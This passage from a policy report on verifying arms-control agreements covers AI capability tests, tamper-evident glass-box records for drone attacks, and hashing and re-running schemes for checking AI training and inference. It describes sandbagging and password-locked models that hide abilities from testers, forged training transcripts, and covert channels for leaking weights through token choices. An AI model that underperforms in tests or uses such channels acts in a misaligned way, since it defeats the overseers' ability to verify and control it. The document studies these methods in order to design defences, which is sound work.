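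The same asymmetry applies to a single model. If a test gets the model to produce working instructions for a forbidden weapon, it proves that the model has that ability. If the test fails to get them, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Harack and colleagues conclude that an evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. They point out that users often keep discovering a model's abilities for months after its release.

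Random testing can show that a model rarely gives forbidden answers, but only to the kind of questions testers ask. If a share *q* of those questions would produce a forbidden answer, the chance of seeing none in *n* randomly chosen questions is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. After 3,000 questions with no forbidden answers, testers can be 95 per cent confident that *q* is below about one in a thousand.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. Even many tests in ordinary English would not have revealed it. The paper also calls the science of evaluating frontier systems nascent, and states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability or behaviour.

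### Models that underperform on purpose

The Morse code case was an oversight, but a developer under a treaty may want the test to find nothing. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test sandbagging. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a developer trains a model to show its forbidden abilities only when a query contains a password, so inspectors without it see an unremarkable model.

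Testers have almost no chance of guessing the password. If it is ten random lower-case letters, there are 26¹⁰ (about 140 trillion) possibilities, so a million different guesses would have roughly a one in 140 million chance of finding it. Testers can also try to bring out hidden abilities by training the model a little further. This usually works by strengthening faint signs of the ability, but Harack and colleagues warn that a well-locked model might show none. They are unsure whether even skilled people with access to all the code, data and weights would detect the hidden ability, unless they had the time and computing power to run the developer's algorithm on data they trusted and see how capable the resulting models ought to be.

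Scher and Thiergart consider that a model, and not only its developer, might hold back during a test. They say an agreement might need proof that testers have drawn out a model's full capabilities, but note that this "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems". Gubrud and Altmann wrote something very similar about weapons software in 2013, though the difficulty they described was partly a lack of access. For frontier models, the difficulty remains even if inspectors may look at everything.

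A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to pass them, so Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep at least part of their test content private. This helps somewhat, but it would not expose a password-locked model, which behaves well whatever inspectors ask unless they include the password.

### Changing a model after the test

The software update problem also applies to frontier AI, because a model can be changed after it has passed its tests. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little more to change its behaviour, takes relatively little computing power. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern completely if many people have copies of the weights. A developer can also change what a model can do without changing its weights, by giving it new tools, more computing time for each answer, or other models to work with.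 Harack and colleagues worry in particular about large systems assembled from smaller models, since automated tests of one part might not reveal how it will work with the rest.

They discuss two ways to keep an approved model as it was. One is to hold all copies in a few secure places, where inspectors can check any modification. The other is to build models that are extremely hard to fine-tune. Early work on such models has had some success, but inspectors themselves use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities, so they might miss a locked ability in a model that nobody could modify.

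Data centres are easier to check than weapons in this respect because their hardware stays in one place. A verifier could in principle check regularly that the model running there has the same digital fingerprint as the model that passed the original test, which is not possible with a drone over a battlefield. These checks would detect secret replacement of the weights, but not flaws that the original test missed.

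### What the later proposals took from this

The frontier AI proposals mostly follow the earlier lesson that an agreement should not depend on reading software. Shavit's scheme checks a record of how a developer trained a model rather than trying to infer the model's capabilities from its weights. Harack and colleagues focus on chips and model development because they expect rules at that stage to be easier to verify than rules on use. Their citations on the software update problem show that they knew the earlier lesson. But the decision to look at computing power may have had other causes, since anyone who knows how frontier models work would see that their weights are unreadable.

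Computing power suits verification because chips are finite. "This state has carried out no forbidden training run" is also a negative claim, but a verifier can limit the size of a possible hidden run by subtracting the chips whose work is accounted for. If a state has 100,000 chips and can account for the work of 97,000, a hidden run can use at most 3,000. At the chip speed and efficiency in the earlier training example, those would need about 96 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, compared with 29 days for 10,000 chips. Harack and colleagues warn that secret chip production would make the count wrong. Still, each chip the state accounts for reduces the possible violation, whereas passing another test does not similarly reduce the number of things a model might be able to do.

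The proposals have been less consistent about capabilities. Harack and colleagues suggest combining three checks: that the planned data and methods comply, that the developer trained the model as planned, and that the finished model has or lacks certain abilities. The third check can again require proof that an ability is absent. Scher and Thiergart likewise include evaluations that international inspectors would watch. Both papers acknowledge the difficulty, and Harack and colleagues write that evaluations can "(attempt to)" prove such things. But a treaty that allowed a model only after testers had certified it as safe would need the kind of assurance that Gubrud and Altmann thought unobtainable for weapons. Tests would be more useful in a treaty as a way to catch violations, because a positive result is evidence of a violation and inspectors would not have to treat a negative result as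 proof of compliance.

Harack and colleagues also suggest limiting model size to somewhat below that of the smallest model that, based on public knowledge, could pose a significant threat. Inspectors could then measure a model's size instead of judging what it can do. However, they think a developer hiding forbidden abilities would most likely need a secret advance in algorithms. Such an advance might make a model below the limit dangerous without the knowledge of the people who set the limit.

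## Tamper-evident records of each attack

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed sealed records that would let a state show, after an attack, that a person had ordered it. The state would film and log every attack by a remotely operated weapon and keep the record itself. The treaty organisation would get only a hash of the record, made within moments of the attack, and could use it later to check whether the state had changed the record.

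Gubrud and Altmann assumed that states would accept inspections, extra record-keeping and monitoring devices on their weapons if the devices revealed very little and did not cost too much. They called their design a "conceptual sketch". Eleven years later, Altmann was still asking computer scientists and engineers to build the devices, test them in simulations and study systematically how a state might cheat.

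### What the console records

The operator of a remotely controlled drone works at a console in a ground station. For each attack, the console would store:

- the video and other data that the operator saw
- a second video of the operator's hands on the controls and the operator's view of the console
- the commands that the console received
- codes for the identities of the operator and of the commander who is accountable for the attack, who may be the same person

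The identity codes might be stored in physical keys that the operator and commander have to guard personally, and the weapon would not work without them. A code shows only that someone used the key, so if someone else borrowed it, the record would name the wrong person. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They aim instead for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge, because the video, the commands and the keys would all have to be consistent.

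The record covers a short period that starts just before the operator selects the target and ends, in Altmann's version, shortly after the command to fire. Altmann writes that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, so they would only have to add software for the hashes and devices to store them. He thinks the cost would be negligible compared with that of the weapons.

### The glass boxes

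Once the record is finished, a device on the console called a glass box stores its hash, together with the time at which the operator gave the command to fire. Gubrud and Altmann chose "glass" over "black" because the box's hardware and software would be open for anyone to study. The hash and the time together form a use of force identifier. (In his 2024 article Altmann uses the term more broadly, for the hashes and times from both the console and the weapon.)

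The weapon carries a second glass box, which detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun. It could use its own sensor, a signal from the weapon, or both, though its own sensor seems much better because the state controls the weapon's signals. The box stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the radio link, and the box on the weapon stores a copy.

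This allows two checks. First, the command must carry an earlier time than the firing. Second, the copy of the identifier shows that this weapon was in contact with this console at about the time of the attack. Neither check proves that the command caused the shot, since a drone could receive a genuine command and fire a second later without acting on it. The first check also needs accurate clocks. If the drone's clock ran two seconds slow, a legitimate attack could look like a violation, and Gubrud and Altmann do not say how the two boxes would keep the same time.

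| Data | Who keeps it | When the treaty organisation gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Console record: video, commands, identities | The state | Only in an inquiry |
| Data from the weapon | The state | Only in an inquiry |
| Hash of the console record and time of the command | Both glass boxes | At regular inspections |
| Hash of the weapon's data and time of firing | The glass box on the weapon | At regular inspections |

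During the regular inspections, the organisation's staff would also check that the boxes work and that the state has installed them properly. The times in the organisation's database would show anyone who broke into it when a state had attacked and how often. Gubrud and Altmann write that an intruder would find only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes.

In an inquiry, the organisation asks the state for the full record of one attack, computes its hash and compares the result with the hash it already holds. If they match, the inspectors can examine the video and commands. Gubrud and Altmann add that the state could reveal only selected details. A single hash of the whole record would not allow this, because the inspectors would need the whole record to compute it. The console would have to hash each piece of the record separately and then hash the list of those hashes.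 The state could then hand over one piece and the list, and the inspectors could check that piece without seeing the others. Short pieces, such as a name, would need added random characters, like Maria's football prediction.

### Choosing which attacks to check

The 2013 paper proposed opening a record only if there was enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack. Gubrud suggested in 2014 that a quota of random checks might be added. In Altmann's 2024 version, the organisation picks attacks to check either at random or when someone who has doubts issues a challenge.

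Random checks can work well with fairly small samples. Suppose a state carries out 1,000 remote attacks in a year, and the records of 20 of them would show that no person gave the command. If the organisation draws 100 attacks at random, it has about an 88 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 20. But it can only draw from the identifiers it holds, so only a challenge could reveal an attack that produced no identifier.

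Altmann would have the organisation wait until the record no longer matters to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. Monitoring attacks as they happen would be too intrusive and might give an enemy useful information. But a war can be over in less than a year, so this is slow by Nitze's standard of timely detection. The scheme would be much better at deterring a state that expects to answer for its conduct afterwards than one that expects to win quickly.

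To get the hashes to the organisation sooner, Altmann suggests that control stations copy them to a national server, from which the organisation downloads them through a secure channel. The state runs this server and could tamper with it, but if the boxes still held the original hashes, inspectors would notice the tampering at their next visit.

Some weapons destroy themselves and their glass boxes when they attack. For these, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack and the station compute and store both hashes. This saves the data but weakens the check, because all the evidence comes from the state's own station and no separate box has recorded the time of the attack. An enemy could also block the last data by jamming the radio link. Altmann says the rules for such weapons still need to be worked out.

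### One attack from command to inquiry

Here is how the scheme might work for one invented attack, in which a registered drone fires a missile at a truck:

- 14:02:30: The record begins. The operator is watching the truck on the screen.
- 14:02:41: The operator moves the cursor to the truck and selects it.
- 14:03:05: The commander approves the attack.
- 14:03:12.0: The operator presses the fire control, and the console's glass box notes the time.
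- 14:03:13.4: The drone's glass box detects the launch and notes the time.
- 14:03:20: The record ends. The console's glass box stores the record's hash next to the time of the command.
- 14:03:22: A copy of this identifier reaches the drone's glass box.

Three weeks later, inspectors visit the base and download the contents of both boxes. Seven months after the attack, the organisation selects it at random and asks for the records. The state hands over the console record and the drone's data, and both match their hashes. The launch came 1.4 seconds after the command, which is plausible for a radio link and a missile launcher. The video shows a truck and a hand pressing the control at the right moment.

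If the drone's box had recorded the launch at 14:03:11.2 instead, the operator's command could not have caused it. Unless one of the clocks was wrong, the inspectors would have found an autonomous attack, even if the video of a person pressing a button was genuine.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

A record can fail as evidence in more than one way:

- Integrity means that the record is the same today as when the console made the hash.
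- Completeness means that every attack has a record and that no record lacks a part it should have.
- Truth means that the record shows what really happened.

The hash protects only the integrity of the records. The scheme relies on the duty to register weapons and on inspections of the boxes to make sure the records are complete. It relies on agreement between the two boxes, and on the difficulty of faking video, commands and keys together, to make sure they are true. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore do better to feed the console false data or use a weapon that has no box than to attack the hash.

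### A record altered afterwards

Suppose a computer program at the console, not the operator, gave the command at 14:03:12. The original video shows the operator's hands resting in their lap. A week later, an officer realises the video would be damaging in an inquiry and replaces a few seconds with footage of a hand pressing the control. The new file has a completely different hash, so the inspectors know it is not the file the console recorded.

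If a record does not match its hash, the mismatch does not show what the original contained. A damaged disk or an innocent conversion of the video to another format would also cause a mismatch. The state might also say that it has lost the record, perhaps in an enemy strike on the ground station. A hash cannot restore lost data, so the treaty would need a rule for missing and mismatched records, which Gubrud and Altmann do not propose. Without such a rule, a state could hide incriminating records by claiming to have lost them.

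The hash also cannot reveal changes made before 14:03:20. If the state had connected the console to a prepared film of a hand on the controls, the hash would still match the recording. The inspectors would therefore have to examine the camera and its cables as well as the glass box, often enough that the state could not swap them between visits.

### How hard the hash is to forge

To pass off the false video as genuine, an officer needs a second record with the same hash as the first. With SHA-256, finding one by brute force would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Finding *any* two records with matching hashes would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but this helps only a state that prepares both versions before the console seals one of them. A machine that made 10²¹ attempts per second would still need about 11 billion years for this easier search.

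Mathematical shortcuts are the other danger, but Mittelsteadt offers Bitcoin as evidence that they are hard to find. Bitcoin depends on a hash function, and by 2021 nobody had broken that function, even though doing so could have made them a fortune.

AI systems have since become very good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026, an AI model found a new attack on a version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, that had been shortened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, saw no threat to the full version and thought the model's failure to find a stronger attack was perhaps more significant. Hash functions such as SHA-256 belong to the same broad family as AES. The model also weakened HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, the codes that show who sent a message.

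The results Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 concern a different family, lattice-based cryptography. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that one of the four papers describes a quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum computers, but that the attack poses no immediate threat. SHA-256 does not use lattices, so this attack does not apply to it. In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found other weaknesses in internet cryptography. The companies see no immediate threat in these either, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic*. The details are not public, so it is unclear whether any of the weaknesses affects hash functions.

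Signatures are the more likely problem for the glass box scheme. ML-DSA is a signature standard, and Altmann's remote downloads would need signatures of some kind so that the organisation could tell a real glass box from an impostor. (Gubrud also uses the term "digital signatures" in his 2014 post, but he seems to mean the hashes.) If a signature method failed, the organisation could go back to collecting the hashes in person until it had a replacement. A broken hash function would be worse, because it would cast doubt on every record not yet checked. The boxes could guard against this by storing two hashes from unrelated functions, since a forger would then have to match both. Altmann's records also need to stay secure for only about a year, which limits the risk.

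### An operator who only confirms

Now suppose the drone's software recognises the truck by itself and draws a red frame around it. Two seconds later, the operator selects the framed truck, waits for approval and presses the fire control. The record of these events is accurate, complete and unaltered, but the inspectors could still disagree about whether a human chose the target.

Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. It allowed a weapon to suggest targets as long as an operator "selected" them, but its definition of selection did not say what the operator had to do. They asked whether saying "Go" would be enough when the machine offered only one target. Their treaty could require one unmistakable action to select a target, at least when there was any ambiguity, and another to fire. It might also ban control through a brain-computer interface, where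 a conscious decision alone could count as a command.

These rules would make it easier to tell from a record what the operator did, but it would still be hard to judge what they understood. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats at the CCW, begin from the premise that pressing a fire button when prompted by a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really human control. A video of the operator's hands and screens can show what information they had and how long they looked at it, but this is weak evidence of awareness. Two seconds would be suspicious if the picture was unclear, but might be enough for an experienced operator to recognise a tank in an open field.

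The organisation would learn more from several records together than from one. If an operator accepted 200 suggestions in a row, each within a few seconds, it would be difficult to argue that they had judged each target independently. The organisation could look for such patterns by requesting records of consecutive attacks from the same console, though this would require much more data from the state.

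The machine may also have contributed well before the record begins. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) examines the duty to verify targets, taking as an example Israel's reported use of a system called Lavender in the Gaza war. Wolf distinguishes between the legal qualification of a target, its classification, and its identification or location. If software had classified a person as a target days earlier, a record that began moments before the operator's selection would show the operator choosing the target but not the software's contribution. A treaty meant to cover such cases would need longer records, or records from computers other than the console. Its drafters would first have to decide how much human judgement to require, which is a question about the rule on use rather than the glass box.

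### A weapon never registered

The easiest way to defeat the scheme is to leave a weapon out of it. An unregistered drone has no glass box and produces no identifier, so an illegal attack that uses one is missing from the records, even though the organisation's database contains nothing false and every record the state hands over may be genuine.

Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation, so an armed drone without a glass box would itself be a violation. If someone can show that such a drone exists and whose it is, inspectors no longer have to prove that it attacked autonomously. This is a strength because it replaces a question about software with one about a physical object, but it does not help when nobody knows who sent the drone.

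Altmann therefore adds ways to look for weapons outside the register. States would exchange photographs and sizes of their remotely controlled weapons and allow base inspections and observers at manoeuvres. The organisation could interview witnesses and search the internet for signs of violations. These methods suit large drones that fly from known airfields, but seem much less suited to the small, cheap drones that Kallenborn says Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded by the million. Putting a box on each one would burden even an honest state, and a few thousand without boxes would be easy to hide.

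### iPRAW's objections and Altmann's answer

Harack and colleagues cite iPRAW's 2019 overview for two concerns, that human control is difficult to demonstrate and that a state reveals its logs only later. Altmann's 2024 article is relevant to both, though it does not mention iPRAW. Hashing the logs promptly would stop a state from using the delay to rewrite them, and the videos and identity codes would provide evidence of a human command. Neither measure guarantees that the state will hand over the logs. Altmann expects that a state would do so to demonstrate its compliance, but leaves open whether states would also show the records to the world or to their own publics. He considers political will the main obstacle.

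He also suggests that states could make such records voluntarily before any treaty exists, as a confidence-building measure. They could give the hashes to a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a recording was authentic. A state that expected false accusations would have some reason to take part. But a state could publish only the records that help it, so this would test the technology more than anyone's compliance.

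### Evidence without cooperation

Kallenborn proposes to rely on what outsiders can observe: how fast drones react, how many attack together and what investigators can learn from the wrecks. This approach also works against states that refuse to record anything. It grew out of *Sherlock Drone*, Kallenborn's RUSI Journal article with Marcel Plichta.

A drone's reaction time can show that it fired without waiting for its remote operator. The operator cannot respond until the video arrives, and the command then has to travel back. If each trip takes 0.4 seconds and a person needs at least 0.3 seconds to react, the command reaches the drone at least 1.1 seconds after the target comes into view. A drone that fires after half a second therefore did not wait for its operator. To establish this, an observer needs good sensors near the attack and has to know when the drone could first see the target.

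The owner could defeat this test by programming the drone to wait. But Altmann thinks faster reaction is probably the strongest military motive for autonomy, so a state that cheated this way would give up much of what it wanted. It would keep other advantages, such as the ability to attack when the enemy jams the drone's radio link.

Large numbers of drones are also suspicious, because people probably cannot coordinate hundreds at once. However, drones following preprogrammed GPS routes can look much the same, and Kallenborn notes that arms control advocates have not been particularly worried about those. A stronger sign is many drones changing their behaviour in response to events. Altmann would treat both unusual speed and an implausible number of independent groups within a swarm as grounds for a challenge. The register would make the second sign more useful, because if 30 groups of drones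 manoeuvred and attacked separately within a minute, the organisation could check whether it held identifiers from enough consoles to account for them.

Drone wrecks may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video, and organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the origins of drone parts. Examining this evidence might reveal the owner of an unregistered weapon, which the glass box scheme cannot do. Commercial drones are easier to investigate because analysts can compare their parts and software with known examples. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

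A missing AI chip is also weaker evidence against autonomy than Kallenborn suggests. Mittelsteadt had warned in 2021 that ordinary processors can run AI, though often more slowly, and may be enough for small drones. Checking for a chip works better for large, expensive drones, which need fast processing, but armies lose far fewer of those. The side that recovers a wreck is also often the builder's enemy, and could remove or plant parts.

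The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack comes from a March 2021 United Nations report, which said that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Turkey's president of defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. The drone's wreckage might have confirmed that it could attack autonomously, but that was hardly in dispute. Investigators would have needed a record from the operator's side to find out whether a person had ordered the attack.

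## Tamper-evident records of AI training and use

Shavit's 2023 proposal was the first detailed design for tamper-evident records of AI training. As in the weapons scheme, the verifier holds only hashes. An inspector picks a chip at random and finds the hash of a piece of some model stored on it. The chip's owner must then show which training run produced that piece, and the verifier can check the answer by repeating part of the run.

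### Snapshots on the chips

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into shards and put one on each chip. At every moment of a training run, each chip therefore holds an up-to-date piece of the model. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, should occasionally take a snapshot of this piece:

1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly freezes the chip.
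2. It copies the shard to storage that the developer controls.
3. It computes the shard's hash and stores it on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts and waits for a receipt.
4. The chip resumes its work.

Snapshots have to happen at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. They also have to be rare, since all the other chips in the run may have to wait while one is frozen. Shavit's calculations assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. Over 30 days, a chip then has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − e⁻³) of storing at least one.

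This part of the design has a gap because the same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such work from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots, and the guarantee would cover only chips whose owners let the verifier monitor them.

### From a snapshot to a training run

An inspector can learn almost nothing from a shard alone, but the settings and data used in the training run almost entirely determine its contents. Even if each weight were rounded to a single bit, a shard could take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different values, so Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer would find it very hard to produce the same shard from a different legitimate training run.

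The developer therefore keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the settings (including the seed for any random numbers), the training data in the order the chips used it, and periodic copies of the whole model, called checkpoints. For each snapshot on its chips, the developer gives the verifier hashes of the matching transcript. If the transcript is genuine, it shows whether the run broke a rule, for example by exceeding a compute threshold or by training on a collection of software exploits.

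To find out whether it is genuine, the verifier could repeat the whole run, but this would cost as much as the original. Shavit instead adapts the 2021 Proof-of-Learning method. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, *k* training steps apart. Starting from the earlier checkpoint *W*ᵢ, it trains on the recorded data for *k* steps and gets its own version of the later one, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

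‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance. The verifier needs the tolerance because the same training steps give slightly different results each time, even on similar hardware.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps, which makes 1,000 segments. A verifier who repeats 20 of them uses 2 per cent of the original computation. If the developer faked 100 segments, the verifier has about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one faked segment.

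No developer would hand its data and weights to a rival government for this test. Shavit therefore proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer loads the transcript into the cluster, which checks it against the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports only whether the transcript passed. A failure leads to an investigation. Shavit would treat a refusal to take part as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

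### Faking a transcript

Shavit does not claim to have solved the problem of forged transcripts. Other researchers had already built forgeries that passed the original Proof-of-Learning test. That test also assumed a weaker opponent, an outsider who has the finished model and wants to claim it as their own. A state that breaks a treaty has the true transcript and might spend more on forging a false one than it spent on training.

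Some forgeries are simple to counter. A developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, to keep each below the compute threshold. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights generated from a short random seed. The verifier can generate the same starting weights from the seed, and a half-trained model will not match them.

The developer could also be required to commit to its settings and data before training begins. It would not yet know when the snapshots will happen or what the weights will be, so it could not design a false transcript that leads to them. This does not work when a model produces its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit to data that do not exist yet. This exception could become large if developers generate more of their training data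 with models.

Forgery was still an open problem two years later. Baker and colleagues write that verification still needs research on a test for code and data designed to fool partial re-running. Shavit points out that the verifier has one advantage, because the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests the verifier will use. The IAEA similarly keeps some of its detection methods secret.

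### How many records to check

The formula for catching a guilty chip works for records of any kind. If a fraction *f* of them would reveal a violation, *s* random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ

For *f* = 1 per cent and *s* = 300, the chance is about 95 per cent. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so 300 checks work as well for a hundred million records as for a hundred thousand, provided the violating share is the same. If a violation shows in only one record in 10,000, the verifier would need about 30,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

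The result depends on several assumptions:

- The prover cannot predict or influence which records the verifier picks, and has committed to all of them beforehand.
- The violation left records. If it happened on a chip that nobody monitors, *f* is zero and no number of checks will help.
- Each check recognises a violation when it meets one. If it does so only half the time, the chance in the example falls from 95 to 78 per cent.
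- Honest records always pass. If one honest record in a thousand fails by accident, 300 checks of a fully compliant state will produce at least one failure about 26 per cent of the time.

False alarms may be the most politically awkward of these. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya points out that a verifier can't tell from a mismatched hash alone whether the cause was cheating or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The checks deter less if cheaters can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to learn the typical false alarms through testing and to agree in advance on steps of further disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

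In Shavit's scheme, the records are the snapshots on the chips, and *f* is the share of chips that took part in the forbidden run and stored a snapshot of it. In Shavit's example, an owner of 100,000 chips uses 314 of them for a year on a run of about 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within a month of its end. GPT-3, the 2020 language model, took about a thirtieth of the computation, and inspectors would have to examine about 24,000 chips a year to have the same chance of catching a run of that size.

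According to Shavit, a developer that uses even fewer chips for longer lowers its chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, because inspectors complete more rounds of checks while the run continues.

Shavit also estimates how many inspections the whole world would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as the best of 2022, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to catch any training run of 10²⁵ operations. If each inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The figure of ten million chips is a guess, and the number of inspections grows in proportion to it.

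A month's delay is also long by Nitze's standard. Shavit suggests that a verifier who wants to stop a run before it finishes could set the detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit.

### Recording at the network link

Unlike Shavit's design, those of 2025 and 2026 cover the use of models as well as their training, and many of them move the recording device from the chip to the cables. Harack and colleagues expect that new mechanisms inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware, whereas separate devices might take only several months of focused effort. Such devices could also monitor chips already in use.

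A device on a network link hashes the data that pass through it and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the prover stores the data. Harack and colleagues would put these devices at the edge of each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that share a task, and at the edge of the data centre. A cheater would then have to defeat at least two devices to send data out unrecorded. Every link between two chips could in theory have a device, but Harack and colleagues consider this impractical because chips that work closely together exchange enormous amounts of data.

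The prover can later reveal the stored data in a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. The computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, run the verifier's tests without showing them to the prover, and then delete the data. Only the results leave the data centre. This is a larger version of Shavit's trusted cluster, and it can check any rule that the parties can write as a computer program.

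Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify such a device in much more detail. It stands between the chips of a data centre and the outside world. Suppose a customer sends a question to a model there:

1. The data centre decrypts the question and passes it to the device.
2. Network messages carry some numbers that the sender may choose freely, such as port numbers, and a cheater could use them as a code. The device replaces them with random ones. Prover and verifier generate these together, each committing to a number before seeing the other's, so neither controls the result.
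3. The device sends messages on at fixed intervals, so that their timing cannot carry a code either.
4. It hashes the content and sends the hash to the verifier. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover a copy of this signal, so the prover can see that nothing except hashes leaves the building.
5. The model's answer goes back through the device in the same way.

Some months later, the verifier picks a hash. The prover looks up which questions and answers it covers and sends them to the verification facility, where a copy of the model answers the same questions again. If the resulting data stream has the same hash, the prover did this work. After enough such checks, the verifier can be confident that the chips had no time for anything else.

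The device is meant to stop the results of a hidden computation from leaving the building, not to detect the computation directly. This works only if the results have no other way out, such as a concealed radio transmitter. Cankaya and colleagues leave guarding the building to others.

Storing all this data is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and the most wasteful format, which puts every token in its own 200-byte package. A year's output would take up about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of what such a data centre costs, and better formats could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

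The wasteful format would also reveal secrets. A model chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered only one token, with nothing unpredictable added, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Maria's random letters prevented this kind of guessing, but here hashing longer stretches of text is enough. The paper estimates that a specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month, and therefore recommends hashing at least ten together.

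### Can a model's answers be repeated?

All of these schemes depend on getting the same result twice, which is difficult. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends partly on how many other customers the chips are serving at the time. In one test, a model answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

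In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested a way round this. The provider and the verifier agree on the random seed the model uses to choose its tokens. The verifier then feeds the question and the recorded answer into its own copy of the model and checks, at each position, whether that copy would have chosen the same token. In these experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, usually only two or three alternatives were plausible.

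To see whether the method would expose a dishonest provider, the researchers ran models whose weights they had compressed to four bits each, a common way to save money that somewhat lowers quality. Within 300 tokens, the test separated these models from honest ones with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. Smaller changes could be harder to find. When one of the models ran on two different types of chip, honest answers varied more, and a slight increase in the randomness of its choices became difficult to detect.

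Re-running also takes little compute compared with the alternatives. The verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once, which is often three to five times as fast as producing them. A cryptographic proof can instead show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a fairly small model.

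The tokens that do not match can carry hidden messages. A cheating operator could choose among plausible tokens to encode the weights of a secret model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured how much data could escape this way. For one 30-billion-parameter model, re-running cut the hidden channel to less than 0.5 per cent of its original capacity. At the traffic volume the paper assumes, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

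This is less reassuring for a very large data centre. Cankaya and colleagues convert the same result to about 0.1 bits per token and apply it to 200,000 chips working at full speed, which together could leak about 40 million bits per second. That is enough to send out the one-terabyte model in under three days. The paper treats this as by far the largest remaining hole in the design. Faked hardware failures could leak only about a thousand bits a day.

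The best remedy would be to make the answers exactly repeatable. Researchers have shown that this is possible if the hardware and software stay the same and the order in which the software adds numbers no longer depends on how many other customers it is serving. Shavit could not count on such software in 2023, but according to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released some in April 2026 for a large model in commercial use, supposedly with little loss of speed. If other developers do the same, a verifier could demand an exact match, which would mostly close the hole.

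### Repeating training

Training is harder to repeat than inference because small differences at one step carry over to the next. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy where developers have optimised training for speed. The paper's method compares gradients, the corrections a model computes at each step, and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment.

Another obstacle is the amount of work that checking takes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) considers a 2021 sampling method impractical at scale because it requires a constant stream of updates to the model's weights. The paper's own method also checks random samples, but uses compact fingerprints of the training to reduce the work per check. It is also meant to show that a developer did *not* use particular data, which would be valuable for a treaty because many possible rules are prohibitions.

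*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides fine-tuning and inference into blocks and records hashes of the state at the start and end of each block. A client can re-run any block without running the earlier ones, so many machines can check different blocks at the same time. The service provider computes the hashes itself, as the developer does for the transcript in Shavit's scheme, and re-running the blocks shows whether the hashes are correct.

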